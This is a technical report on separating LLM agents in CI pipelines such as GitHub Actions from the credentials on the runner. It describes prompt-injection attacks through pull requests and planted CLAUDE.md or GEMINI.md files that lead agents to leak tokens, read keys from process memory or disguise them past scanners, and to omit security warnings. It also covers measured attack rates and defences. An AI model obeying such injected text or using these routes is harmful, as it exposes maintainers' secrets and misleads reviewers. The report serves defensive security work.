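# Isolating an LLM agent from the CI runner that holds the credentials: designs and costs

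## What is a CI runner, and why is an AI agent inside it a risk to credentials?

Continuous integration (CI) means automatically building and testing each proposed change to a program, usually before anyone merges it. On a platform such as GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, an event in a repository starts a pipeline of commands. Software teams now also use language models in these pipelines to review changes, sort bug reports or repair failing tests. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 search of code hosted on GitHub that found roughly 30,300 pipeline files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

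The machine that runs such a pipeline usually also holds keys to the repository and the model provider, and sometimes to a cloud account or a package registry. A model working on that machine can often access those keys, and in many projects anyone with a GitHub account can write text that the model will read.

### A pull request, from event to comment

Suppose a stranger copies a public project into their own GitHub account (the copy is called a fork), changes some code, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the original project. GitHub records this as an event. The project's maintainers have written a workflow, a file that lists events and the work to do for each. In this example, an agent reviews the change. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps, which are either shell commands or ready-made components called actions. GitHub sends each job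 to a runner, the machine that executes it.

According to GitHub, a runner on its hosted service is normally a new virtual machine, and GitHub runs all steps of a job on that machine, where they can exchange files. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, files and devices. A container is lighter. It is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares its host's kernel. GitHub's cheapest hosted runners, which have a single processor, are containers, according to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*. A microVM is a small virtual machine that keeps its own kernel but starts quickly. Whichever of these serves as the runner, it protects other people's jobs from this one but does not protect the steps within the job from each other.

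The job also receives credentials. GitHub gives every workflow a temporary repository token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, whose permissions depend on the project's settings. New repositories get a read-only token by default, but GitHub (2023) found that a significant number of workflows in older repositories still had a token with full write access. Maintainers can also store secrets in the project's settings and pass them to a job. Microsoft's threat-intelligence researchers, who studied Claude Code Action in 2026, list cloud credentials, package-publishing tokens and third-party API keys among the secrets a runner may hold. The review in the example needs at least one stored secret, the API key used to bill for the model.

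An early step copies the repository onto the runner. A later one starts the agent, which is a language model together with the program that carries out its commands. That program is the harness. The model itself usually computes on the provider's servers, so what sits on the runner is the harness, and the harness does the following:

1. It collects the title, description, comments and changed lines of the pull request and builds a prompt from them.
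2. It sends the prompt to the provider, with the API key.
3. The model replies with text or with a tool call, for instance a request to open a file, run a shell command or contact GitHub.
4. The harness executes the call on the runner, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model has produced its review. The harness then uses the repository token to post the review as a comment. Some set-ups also let the agent edit files, create commits and open pull requests.

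### Where the credentials lie

Workflow authors most often supply credentials such as API keys through environment variables, which protect them poorly. These are named values that each process carries and by default passes to every process it starts. Linux also exposes a process's starting environment as a readable file, `/proc/self/environ`, so an agent may be able to get the key with a tool that can only read files. In the configuration that Microsoft tested, Claude Code removed the variables from its shell commands, but its file-reading tool ran inside the main process and could open that file until Anthropic blocked the route in May 2026.

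The step that copies the repository also leaves a credential behind. It needs the repository token to fetch the code, and by default it keeps the token on disk so that later steps can run commands such as `git push` without logging in again. According to GitHub's documentation for the step, *Checkout v7*, version 4 stores the token in the repository's Git configuration, while versions from 6 on store it in a separate file in the runner's temporary directory. The step deletes the token when the job ends, but an agent running inside the job can read it before then. The token isn't encrypted either. Isbarov and colleagues found it in the Git configuration as a base64-encoded header, which anyone can decode. Moving the token to a separate file probably helps against careless uploads of the repository folder, but it doesn't help much against an agent with a shell. One of their attack texts has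 the agent search the temporary directory for the word "AUTHORIZATION". Setting the option `persist-credentials` to false prevents the step from leaving the token on disk.

An agent's commands can also read credentials from the memory of parent processes. A harness can delete the API key from the environment of the commands it launches, as Google's Gemini CLI does, but the harness still needs the key itself. On an ordinary runner, Linux lets a child process read the environment of a parent that belongs to the same user. Isbarov and colleagues recovered the Gemini key this way, with a one-line command that checked the child's environment and then the parent's.

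GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows (GitHub's system for running agents inside Actions), adds SSH keys, workflow logs and configuration files. The configuration files can contain keys for tool servers that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to a model. Most of these places hold credentials because some program in the job needs them, and the easiest way to deliver a credential is to leave it where every process can find it.

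### From fixed scripts to a model that chooses commands

Processes that can read or change one another's data form a single trust domain, so whoever controls one of them can get at what the others hold. By default, everything in a GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain. GitHub describes this as a feature for deterministic automation, since tools combine easily and run fast when they aren't isolated from one another.

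That is a reasonable tradeoff for a fixed script. A maintainer wrote the commands in advance, other maintainers could read them, and a pull request's description doesn't affect which ones run. If the script's author pastes a pull request's title straight into a shell command, though, a stranger can put a command in the title and the shell will run it. The author can fix this by passing the title as a plain value, which the shell doesn't execute.

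An agent's commands don't exist until the model generates them in response to what it has just read, so nobody reviewing the workflow file can list them beforehand. The fix that works for a shell script has no reliable equivalent for an agent, because the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's text reach the model in one stream, and training only affects how likely the model is to treat them differently.

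In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places text in material the agent will read, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. In the simplest case, the attacker writes a pull request description that tells the reviewer to print the Git configuration before starting and paste the output into the review. If the model complies, the harness publishes the token in a comment. The text needn't be visible to people. Microsoft found an issue in a public repository whose author had put the instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser hides but which is still in the raw text the model reads.

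Isbarov and colleagues apply the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" to these agents. The term means the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A review agent on an ordinary runner has all three. It needs the last two because it has to read strangers' contributions and post a reply, but it doesn't need most of the keys on the runner to do the review.

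### Text read as data, files loaded as instructions

The model receives a pull request description as material for the task. Isbarov and colleagues place it at the trust level of an ordinary user message, and newer models increasingly refuse commands in it. Commands can also reach the model through files that coding harnesses load for legitimate project guidance. Claude Code reads a file named `CLAUDE.md`, OpenAI's Codex CLI searches the directory tree for `AGENTS.md`, and the Gemini CLI loads `GEMINI.md` as project memory. These files normally hold guidance such as build commands and style rules, and the harness presents them to the model as instructions from the project's owners.

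In configuration-file injection, an attacker's pull request includes a configuration file that the harness treats as the owner's instructions. If the workflow copies the pull request's version of the project onto the runner, the harness loads the file before the review begins. The model then receives the attacker's text labelled as the owner's and has no reliable way to tell that the label is wrong. A model can learn to refuse suspicious requests in a pull request description, but better refusals alone don't close this route because the harness determines which files count as instructions. In paired tests, Isbarov and colleagues often found that identical text failed in a description but succeeded in a configuration file.

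Such a file needn't contain a request for a secret. In one of their scenarios, the pull request had a flawed security check, and its `CLAUDE.md` included a note to the reviewer that a different team handled that kind of code.

### Why the trigger matters

GitHub has known for years that pull requests from forks are dangerous. The credentials it gives a job that runs on one depend on the trigger, which is the name of the event that starts the workflow.

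| | `pull_request`, opened from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the workflow file | trial merge of the pull request | project's default branch |
| Code copied by default | the same trial merge, with the stranger's files | project's default branch |
| Repository token | read-only | can include write access |
| Other stored secrets | withheld | available |

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that a workflow's access to secrets depends on whose code runs. Under `pull_request`, an outside contributor controls the code and even the workflow file, so GitHub withholds secrets and provides only a read-only token. That token made it difficult for workflows to do harmless tasks such as labeling a fork's pull request or commenting on it, so GitHub added `pull_request_target` (GitHub, 2021). Under this trigger, only the project's own code runs by default,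 so GitHub considers it safe to supply the secrets.

Workflow authors break this arrangement when they use `pull_request_target` and then copy the stranger's version of the code, often because their tests need a secret. If the next step is `make test`, it runs whatever the stranger wrote in the project's build file, which can then access the secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". It can also happen under other triggers that carry secrets, such as `issue_comment`, which fires when somebody comments on an issue or a pull request. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) relays a warning from two security developers at the Python Software Foundation that such triggers have repeatedly caused real incidents.

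GitHub tightened its defaults during 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) announced that version 7 of the checkout step won't copy a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target` unless the workflow's author sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. This restriction doesn't cover code fetched with Git commands or workflows triggered by `issue_comment`. In November, GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) set 2 December as the date for blocking the trigger by default in all public repositories, a month later than first planned. Projects can still allow it through an explicit policy, and private repositories are exempt.

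These measures work poorly for agents. The review in the running example needs the model provider's API key, which is a stored secret, so under `pull_request` it would get no key for a fork's contribution and could not call the model. This pushes a project that wants automatic reviews for outsiders towards `pull_request_target`, and Isbarov and colleagues had to switch their Gemini workflow to it for this reason. To use that trigger safely, GitHub advises inspecting a stranger's code only as data and never executing it. An agent can follow that advice and still be unsafe, because it may read an instruction in the changed lines and then run an ordinary command that belongs to the runner, such as `cat`, without executing the stranger's code.

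The older `pull_request` trigger doesn't fully solve the problem, even if a team finds another way to supply the model key. The default checkout includes configuration files from the pull request's author, so an attacker can still steer the review. GitHub's restrictions on this trigger do make the repository token much less useful to an attacker who steals it.

### The threat model and the two goals

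From here on, we assume the attacker is an outsider who can open a pull request from a fork, post issues and comments, and put any file in their own branch. They cannot push to the project's main branch, read its stored secrets or change its settings. We also assume the workflow starts without a maintainer's approval. Isbarov and colleagues use the same attacker and treat approval as a different way of running the service. Refusing a run stops the review as well as the attack, while approving it restores the exposure.

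The threat model treats the agent as capable of any action its environment permits, however well the model behaved in tests. GitHub similarly assumes that an agent in Agentic Workflows will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and abuse legitimate ones. The assumption applies even to models that refuse most injections, because refusal rates are hard to measure and an attacker can keep rewording. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and even zero successes in five runs would be statistically compatible with a success rate of 43%. The assumption also covers an agent that does damage without an attacker, through a bug or by doing more than its task requires.

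Separating the agent from the credentials has two goals. The first is to stop the agent from reading the credentials, so that it cannot leak them in anything it prints, uploads or writes in a comment. This matters most for long-lived keys, because a thief can use a copied API key from anywhere until its owner revokes it. The second is to prevent misuse of the access the credentials grant. An agent that never sees the repository token can still do harm if another program uses the token on its behalf without checking the request.

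Microsoft describes a case of such misuse in a fork of a large documentation project, where an AI bot handled new issues and could open pull requests. Someone filed an issue requesting "diagnostic telemetry" with step-by-step directions, and the bot inserted an invisible image tag into a documentation page. If anyone had merged the change, the tag would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker. The attacker could exploit the bot's ordinary permission to propose changes without seeing its credentials.

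## What happens when the agent and the credentials share a runner?

Isbarov and colleagues tested this threat model on live GitHub workflows that kept the agent and its credentials on one runner. The workflows used tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. At least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity succeeded against each provider's tool.

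Their framework, GitInject, attacks only repositories that the researchers own. For each run, it creates a public repository, installs a workflow with its secrets, and triggers the workflow with an event that contains the attack text, such as a new pull request. GitHub executes the workflow as it would for any other project. When the jobs finish, GitInject records the outcome and deletes the repository.

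For most attacks, a script queries GitHub to check whether the attack succeeded, for example whether a token has appeared in a public comment, and nothing in the attack text can influence the result. A misled review leaves no such trace, because the attack succeeds when a warning is missing. For those attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded each review against a rubric, and the researchers then read every verdict.

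### Which attacks worked

The eleven named attacks made 23 combinations of attack and workflow, because not every attack applies to every workflow. Each combination ran five times per model. In 15 of the 23, the attack worked on at least one model.

| Attacker's aim | Combinations tried | Worked on at least one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steal a token or API key | 10 | 5 |
| Get a flawed change past the reviewer | 6 | 5 |
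| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the model bill | 4 | 4 |

The total of 15 overstates the danger from newer models, because a combination counts even if only one older model obeys. Counting only the newest model tested in each combination leaves 8 of the 23, and 4 of those are the billing attack.

The mildest attack runs up the owner's bill. The attacker fills a pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and prompts the agent to write at length. The harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, so the owner pays for the long description several times. One such pull request cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. The attacker pays nothing, and a hundred of these pull requests would cost the owner at most about $111.

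### Descriptions and configuration files

Where the attacker put the text mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. The table counts successful attacks, excluding the billing attack.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Text in a configuration file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
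| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

In total, attacks succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts when the text was in a pull request or issue, and in 14 of 18 when it was in a configuration file. These totals don't cover the same attacks, so it is fairer to compare identical texts delivered both ways. The seven models that followed instructions in a configuration file provide 14 such pairs. The text worked only in the configuration file in 10 pairs, and in both places in the other 4.

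On all three Gemini models, the instruction to steal Google's API key from the harness's process failed in every run when it came in a pull request description and worked in every run when it came in `GEMINI.md`.

The attacks on the reviewer's judgment don't involve a credential. In the scenario with the flawed security check, the new code compares secret values with an ordinary equality test, and an attacker can time the test to learn how much of a guess was right. Claude flagged the flaw when the pull request had no `CLAUDE.md`, but with the attacker's file present, it described the comparisons as properly handled and raised only unrelated points.

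Every GitHub result was either five successes in five runs or none. Language models usually vary more than this, so the attacks may depend on exact wording. To test this, Isbarov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of two attacks for each place of delivery. All the paraphrases in configuration files worked and all those in descriptions failed. They ran each paraphrase only once, and only against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

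Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused both configuration-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini in the test, complied with both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and we can't tell from the data whether the refusals came from better training or a better system prompt. So a team can't count on its next model upgrade to stop these attacks.

The researchers also tried two of the Claude attacks, the token theft and the misled review, on GitLab and on an agent for pull requests on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When placed in configuration files, both attacks worked in all five runs on each of the three platforms. When placed in descriptions, both failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked in all five runs and the misled review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives descriptions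 the same trust level as configuration files, but they didn't verify this. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own AI product.

### Why simulated tests gave wrong answers

Most earlier tests of prompt injection didn't use a real machine. In benchmarks such as AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, a program intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues rebuilt their attacks in all three and compared the benchmarks' predictions with live outcomes for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack succeeded in 14 of the live runs and failed in 55.

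AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that succeeded live and predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 successes, but they agreed with the live result more often than AgentDojo did (80% of cases versus 74%) because they predicted failure every time and most of the attacks failed.

The errors arose because the benchmarks don't simulate the runner. When a model obeyed an instruction to read the Git configuration, the simulated shell returned nothing, so the benchmark recorded a failed attack. On a real runner, the same command returns the token that the checkout step left there. AgentDojo also predicted success for attacks that a sandbox or firewall blocks in practice. The benchmarks weren't meant to model CI, so the researchers don't consider this a fault, and they expect that adding the runner's state would reduce the errors.

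They also discarded one of their own attacks after a live test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had suggested hiding instructions in a failing test's error message, which a repair agent would later read in the logs. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved a release label to an unreviewed version of the code. But from a stranger's fork, the workflow never started, because it had a condition that depended on a field GitHub leaves empty for forks. A tester who looked only at the model's behavior would have missed this and reported a serious vulnerability.

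### Measures that leave the agent where it is

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences that a maintainer can add to an ordinary workflow. They used the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request, and five harmless review tasks to measure how useful the agent remained. These tasks include finding a vulnerability, noticing a gap in the tests and spotting outdated documentation.

| Configuration | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Which attacks these were |
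| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | all |
| Checkout token not left on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | four misled reviews, theft of the Gemini key, billing |
| Restricted tools, without the shell | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | four misled reviews, billing |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | token theft and misled review through the description, billing |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | none |
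| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | all |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | misled review through the description, billing |
| Those three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | none |

Setting `persist-credentials` to false keeps the repository token off the disk, which stops three thefts, but the Gemini key stays in the harness's process. This was the only measure that didn't break any of the harmless tasks, and the researchers recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent.

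Restricting the agent's tools goes further and blocks all four thefts, because the agent loses the shell commands that searched files and process memory. One harmless task needed the shell, so the agent could no longer complete it. The restriction doesn't prevent misled reviews, because a reviewer can leave out a warning without using a shell. It also doesn't stop the billing attack, because the model still reads the long description and replies to it.

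Removing Markdown files stops the harness from loading the attacker's `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`, so all six configuration-file attacks fail. The attacks in the description don't depend on a file, so they still work. This defence may also become less effective over time. The Gemini CLI already loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't attack through those files, but a Markdown filter wouldn't catch them, and vendors can add new kinds of configuration file with any release.

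All nine attacks in the test come from outsiders, so running the agent only for trusted authors was guaranteed to stop them. A malicious configuration file that somebody merged before this filter was in place would still work. The filter also loses one task in five, and the loss would probably be greater for a project that gets most of its contributions from outsiders, who would no longer get an automatic review.

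Removing the agent's permission to merge stops none of the nine attacks. The agent still leaks the token or overlooks the flaw, although the change no longer merges automatically. That helps if a person then reads the code carefully, but that person may rely on a review that the attacker has influenced.

When a project combines the token, tool and Markdown measures, two attacks still succeed, and both also succeed against each measure alone. The combination breaks one harmless task. Two of the measures each break one task on their own, so it is presumably the same task. The researchers recommend this combination as a baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. Adding the filter for trusted authors stops the remaining two attacks but breaks a second harmless task.

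In all eight configurations in the table, the harness and its model key stay on the runner where the agent's commands execute. The study therefore doesn't measure what full separation would add to the simpler measures, or how well it would work in their place. The attack mechanisms suggest that moving the keys off the runner should stop the thefts. It wouldn't stop the two attacks that still work against the simpler measures, because they don't use a key.

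The small samples also make these numbers uncertain. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. There were only five harmless tasks, so a difference of one task between two rows means little. The providers have known about the attacks since the researchers disclosed them, so some results may no longer hold.

The theft of the Gemini key applies only to projects that changed the workflow trigger as the researchers did, an option that Google documents with a security warning. The Claude and Codex review workflows kept the `pull_request` trigger, with its restrictions on forks, so it's unclear how often a stranger could reproduce those results on a public project with default settings.

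### Two searches of public workflows

GitInject shows what can happen in a few workflows, but not how many projects are exposed. Two research groups have searched public repositories for vulnerable workflows, but their main figures measure different things.

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues analyzed 13,392 workflows that use AI components, from 10,792 repositories, without running them. Their program traces text that an outsider controls, such as an issue title, to see whether it reaches a model's prompt, and also traces the model's output into later commands. If no check on the user's identity blocks the path, the program reports a vulnerability. It reported 519, and after reading them the researchers judged 496 exploitable.

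"Exploitable" here means that a human reader agreed that the path was open, not that anybody carried out the attack. There is some outside confirmation from maintainers. The researchers formally reported 85 cases and got 26 responses, and in 24 cases the maintainers accepted the report or fixed the workflow.

In 393 of the 496 cases, the workflow uses `actions/ai-inference`, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the text. The danger is that a later script trusts this text. For example, a GitHub template for summarizing new issues pasted the model's summary into a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text, and the shell would run whatever followed. GitHub corrected the template in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged still used the old version. In the other 103 cases, which are closest to the subject of this report, untrusted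 text reached an agent with tools.

The severity also varies a lot. In an example workflow Google published, a malicious issue could lead the model to name a different issue, and a script would then change that issue's labels. This is a nuisance, far less serious than a stolen publishing key. Of the 496 cases, 79% include an operation that writes to GitHub, and 62% include running a shell command or another tool.

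*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 4,174 of 112,568 workflows in active repositories as hijackable. Its tool, JAW, first works out which event would start the agent. It then runs a copy of the workflow in a private test repository with fake secrets, records how an outsider's text appears in the final prompt, and checks which tools the agent can actually use. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an attack, and JAW runs it and uses any failure to improve the next attempt.

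The JAW researchers call a workflow hijackable if it puts an attacker's text in the prompt, has sensitive credentials within reach while it runs, and gives the agent the means to read and disclose them. These are conditions for an attack, and it's unclear whether JAW completed one on each of the 4,174 workflows that the researchers say can be hijacked. They do require a working exploit before they count something as a new vulnerability. They list nine GitHub workflows individually, and the owners of seven responded with acknowledgments or bounties.

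Both searches flag 3.7% of their workflows only by coincidence, because their denominators differ. Wang and colleagues divide by workflows that use AI components, whereas Fendley and colleagues divide by a general collection of workflows, so the rate among agent workflows alone must be higher than 3.7% in the Fendley data. Fendley and colleagues also assume a more capable attacker. They include cases in which a maintainer starts the agent without noticing hidden text, or approves harmless text that the attacker then edits before the agent reads it, whereas Wang and colleagues treat a maintainer's approval as an effective guard. This difference probably accounts for part of the gap between 496 and 4,174.

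### A tool outside the sandbox

Microsoft examined a workflow that used Claude Code Action, whose vendor had already partly isolated the agent. The action can run shell commands in Bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox, and automatically removes secrets from their environment when a workflow lets people without write access start the agent. But the file-reading tool ran outside this protection and could still get the Anthropic API key.

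The researchers set up a test workflow that users without write access could trigger, so the protection was active. Their attack text presented the task as a compliance review and had the model alter the key before printing it. The alteration also got past two other defences. The model didn't refuse, apparently because the output no longer looked like a credential, and GitHub's secret scanner didn't redact the key because it looks for known key formats. Depending on the workflow, the altered key could leave through a web request, a comment or the public log, and an attacker who knows how it was altered can restore it.

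Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it six days later. The researchers demonstrated it in a laboratory, against one configuration. An hour of automated probing from outside found nothing, and they succeeded only after they gave an AI model the action's source code and guided its search.

The case shows a limit of the tool restrictions in GitInject's table, which removed the shell commands that the tested attacks used. This attack needed only a tool that reads files. Fendley and colleagues found the same weakness in other products. For example, lists of permitted commands often include one that has the same effect as a forbidden one. As long as the key is on the machine, the vendor has to block every way of reaching it, including through any tools added later.

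### The Cline package

One incident reached ordinary users. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the only change was an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, alongside Cline. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's extensions for code editors were not affected.

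The theft probably began with a Claude-based agent that Cline's maintainers had added on 21 December 2025 to sort new issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that anyone with a GitHub account could use a prompt injection against this agent to reach the secrets Cline used to publish its software.

An attacker could steal those secrets even if the agent's job didn't hold them. GitHub lets workflows cache downloaded packages so that later runs start faster, and Willison explains that the issue-sorting workflow and the nightly release workflow used the same cache entry. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache with junk until GitHub evicted the genuine entry, and then store a version containing code that steals secrets. The release workflow, which had the publishing token, would load that version on its next run. The shared cache therefore put the two workflows in one trust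 domain, even though they ran on different runners.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent. Cline then replaced its credentials but deleted the wrong token at first, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* by the security vendor grith. Grith also writes that the thief was an unknown person who had found Khan's demonstration in his test repository. The attacker certainly used a stolen publishing token, but the link between the agent and the theft isn't fully established. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used the prompt injection.

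The Hacker News reports that Cline has since moved its publishing to OpenID Connect. A workflow now proves its identity to the registry and receives short-lived access, so there is no permanent token to steal.

### Would most of these attacks fail in practice?

Most reported attacks on AI workflows would arguably fail against a real project, because an attacker has to succeed at four steps in a row. They must be able to start the workflow. Their text must reach the model, which depends on what the harness includes in the prompt. The model must then obey, and the stolen access must be useful. A repository token covers only one repository and lasts only as long as the job, and a provider may revoke a leaked API key quickly. An attacker with an even chance at each step would succeed about 6% of the time.

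The data support part of this. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which untrusted text could flow into a prompt, and 362 of them had an effective check on who could start the agent. The share with protection is probably higher, because their method can't detect protection outside the workflow file, such as a rule that a maintainer must approve a stranger's run. In GitInject, a platform rule blocked an attack on the release label that would otherwise have worked. Models also refuse most attacks placed in descriptions. In the simulator comparison, 55 of the 69 combinations failed when run live, although the researchers had included some of those because they expected the infrastructure to block them.

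The argument is weaker when an issue starts the workflow. In 86% of the cases Wang and colleagues confirmed, the untrusted text comes from the title or body of an issue. Anyone can open an issue on most public projects, and GitHub's restrictions on forks don't protect against this.

It also relies too much on refusals. Seven of GitInject's nine models obeyed configuration files, so we can't infer much about that route from high refusal rates for descriptions. And a model that refuses a fixed text may still obey an attacker who keeps trying. GitInject's attempt to steal the Gemini key through a description failed in all five runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fendley and colleagues tried to steal credentials held by the same Google component, on the same model, through an issue comment, and let JAW revise its text after each failure. It succeeded after six attempts on average. The versions and prompts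 may have differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But JAW succeeded on all nine pairs of component and model in that experiment, averaging six attempts or fewer on each, and two of the three components restricted the agent's commands.

The 6% figure unrealistically assumes that the attacker picks a target at random and that the defences are independent. Anyone can read the workflow files in a public repository, so an attacker can look for a project that lacks the first two defences and has valuable credentials. Projects also copy each other's workflows and mistakes. The 4,174 workflows that Fendley and colleagues found rely on 15 components, and an attack on one user of a component will often work on others with little change.

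For these reasons, the number of projects from which a stranger could steal credentials today is probably much smaller than 496 or 4,174, but no study has measured it. This should give a project's maintainers little reassurance unless they know which of the four defences they have. Any GitHub user could start Cline's agent, and the project's publishing token was still valid eight days after Khan's disclosure.

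## Where can the boundary between the agent and the credentials be placed?

In the GitInject thefts, the agent's commands ran on the same machine as the credentials, usually under a user account that could read them. A team can separate the agent from the credentials by restricting the agent's process, putting the agent in a container or a microVM, or moving it to another machine. It can also split the agent, running only the tool calls in a sandbox and keeping the harness outside.

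*A field guide to sandboxes for AI* recommends asking what the code in a sandbox shares with the host, what it can touch, and what survives between runs. For credentials, it also matters which side of the boundary each key is on, because even a strong sandbox doesn't protect a key passed into it. A job usually involves several credentials, and most real systems don't keep them all in the same place. For instance, OpenAI's action for Codex keeps the model key on the agent's machine, while its example workflow now gives permission to post comments only to a different machine.

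### A restricted process on the same runner

The smallest change to an ordinary workflow is to leave the agent on the runner and remove its privileges. The theft of the Gemini key worked because the agent's commands and the harness ran under the same user account. A separate account for the key would block that route, but root, the administrator account, can read any process, and the default account on GitHub's hosted runners can normally run commands as root with `sudo`. Moving the key into a process owned by root therefore protects it only if the agent can't use `sudo`.

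The Codex action does both. A small proxy program, which Bolin describes in *responses-api-proxy*, reads the OpenAI key from its standard input when it starts. It then accepts model requests from programs on the same machine, adds the key to each one and forwards it to OpenAI. Bolin expects a privileged user to start the proxy, for instance with `sudo`, and unprivileged users to send it requests. By default, the action removes the runner account's `sudo` access before it starts Codex. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (2026) counts this default among the protections that other vendors' actions lacked when researchers disclosed attacks on them.

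Removing `sudo` isn't enough on its own, because there are other ways to become root. The runner account can also send commands to the Docker daemon, a background program that runs as root and starts containers. Anyone who controls the daemon can have it start a container with the host's files inside. The September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes how the action closes this route and others on Linux:

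- It removes the account's access to the Docker daemon and to similar services that root owns.
- It sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which stops Codex and every program it starts from gaining privileges by launching something like `sudo`.
- It clears Codex's capabilities, the separate permissions into which Linux divides root's power, such as changing network settings or inspecting other users' processes.

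OpenAI's October 2025 documentation mentioned only the loss of `sudo`, so a team using a pinned old release should check which of these protections it has.

By default, the action also runs the commands in a Bubblewrap sandbox. Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes, network interfaces or user accounts, so a program can't open a file or inspect a process outside that view. Without root, Bubblewrap needs a user namespace, which gives an ordinary user root's powers over the namespace but not over the host. Ubuntu restricts user namespaces because they let ordinary users reach kernel code that otherwise only root could reach. The Codex action lifts that restriction on hosted runners, so although the sandbox limits access to files and the network, it probably exposes somewhat more of the kernel to attack.

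This placement protects the proxy's memory from ordinary commands, but it doesn't hide files that the runner account can read, such as the repository token that the checkout step leaves on disk. In May 2026, OpenAI's example workflow still left the token there, and the job's token had permission to write to pull requests. By September, the example no longer stored the token and gave the agent's job only read access. To steal a credential, an attacker therefore needs either a mistake by the workflow's author or a flaw in the kernel or in one of the runner's privileged programs.

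Some settings weaken the protection further. In the action's `read-only` mode, Codex can't change files or use the network directly, but it keeps its elevated privileges. OpenAI warns that Codex could then read the key from the proxy's memory. On Windows runners, the action has no sandbox and runs only if the author selects a mode named `unsafe`.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action places the boundary inside the agent. In the configuration that Microsoft examined, only the shell commands ran in Bubblewrap, while the harness and its file-reading tool stayed outside with the Anthropic key. By default, only people with write access can start the agent, according to *Security*, a page of the action's documentation. This limits who can trigger an attack, but a maintainer may still start the agent on a stranger's pull request. The action may then leave secrets in the commands' environment, because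 it removes them automatically only in workflows that people without write access can start.

### What happens when the sandbox doesn't start

GitLab's Duo Agent Platform also runs agents on CI runners, and it wraps the whole agent in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which uses Bubblewrap on Linux. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox blocks access to SSH keys and allows writes only to the working directory and `/tmp`. It passes on only the environment variables that the platform and Git need. By default, the agent can connect to GitLab's domains and to the machine it runs on. The Git credentials are presumably inside the sandbox, since the agent performs Git operations itself.

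All of these restrictions depend on the job's container image. GitLab's default image has included the runtime since version 0.0.6. If a project uses its own image without the runtime, or the job isn't allowed to create namespaces, GitLab fails open, meaning that it runs the agent anyway with no network or file restrictions, even those an administrator has configured. It prints a warning in the job's log.

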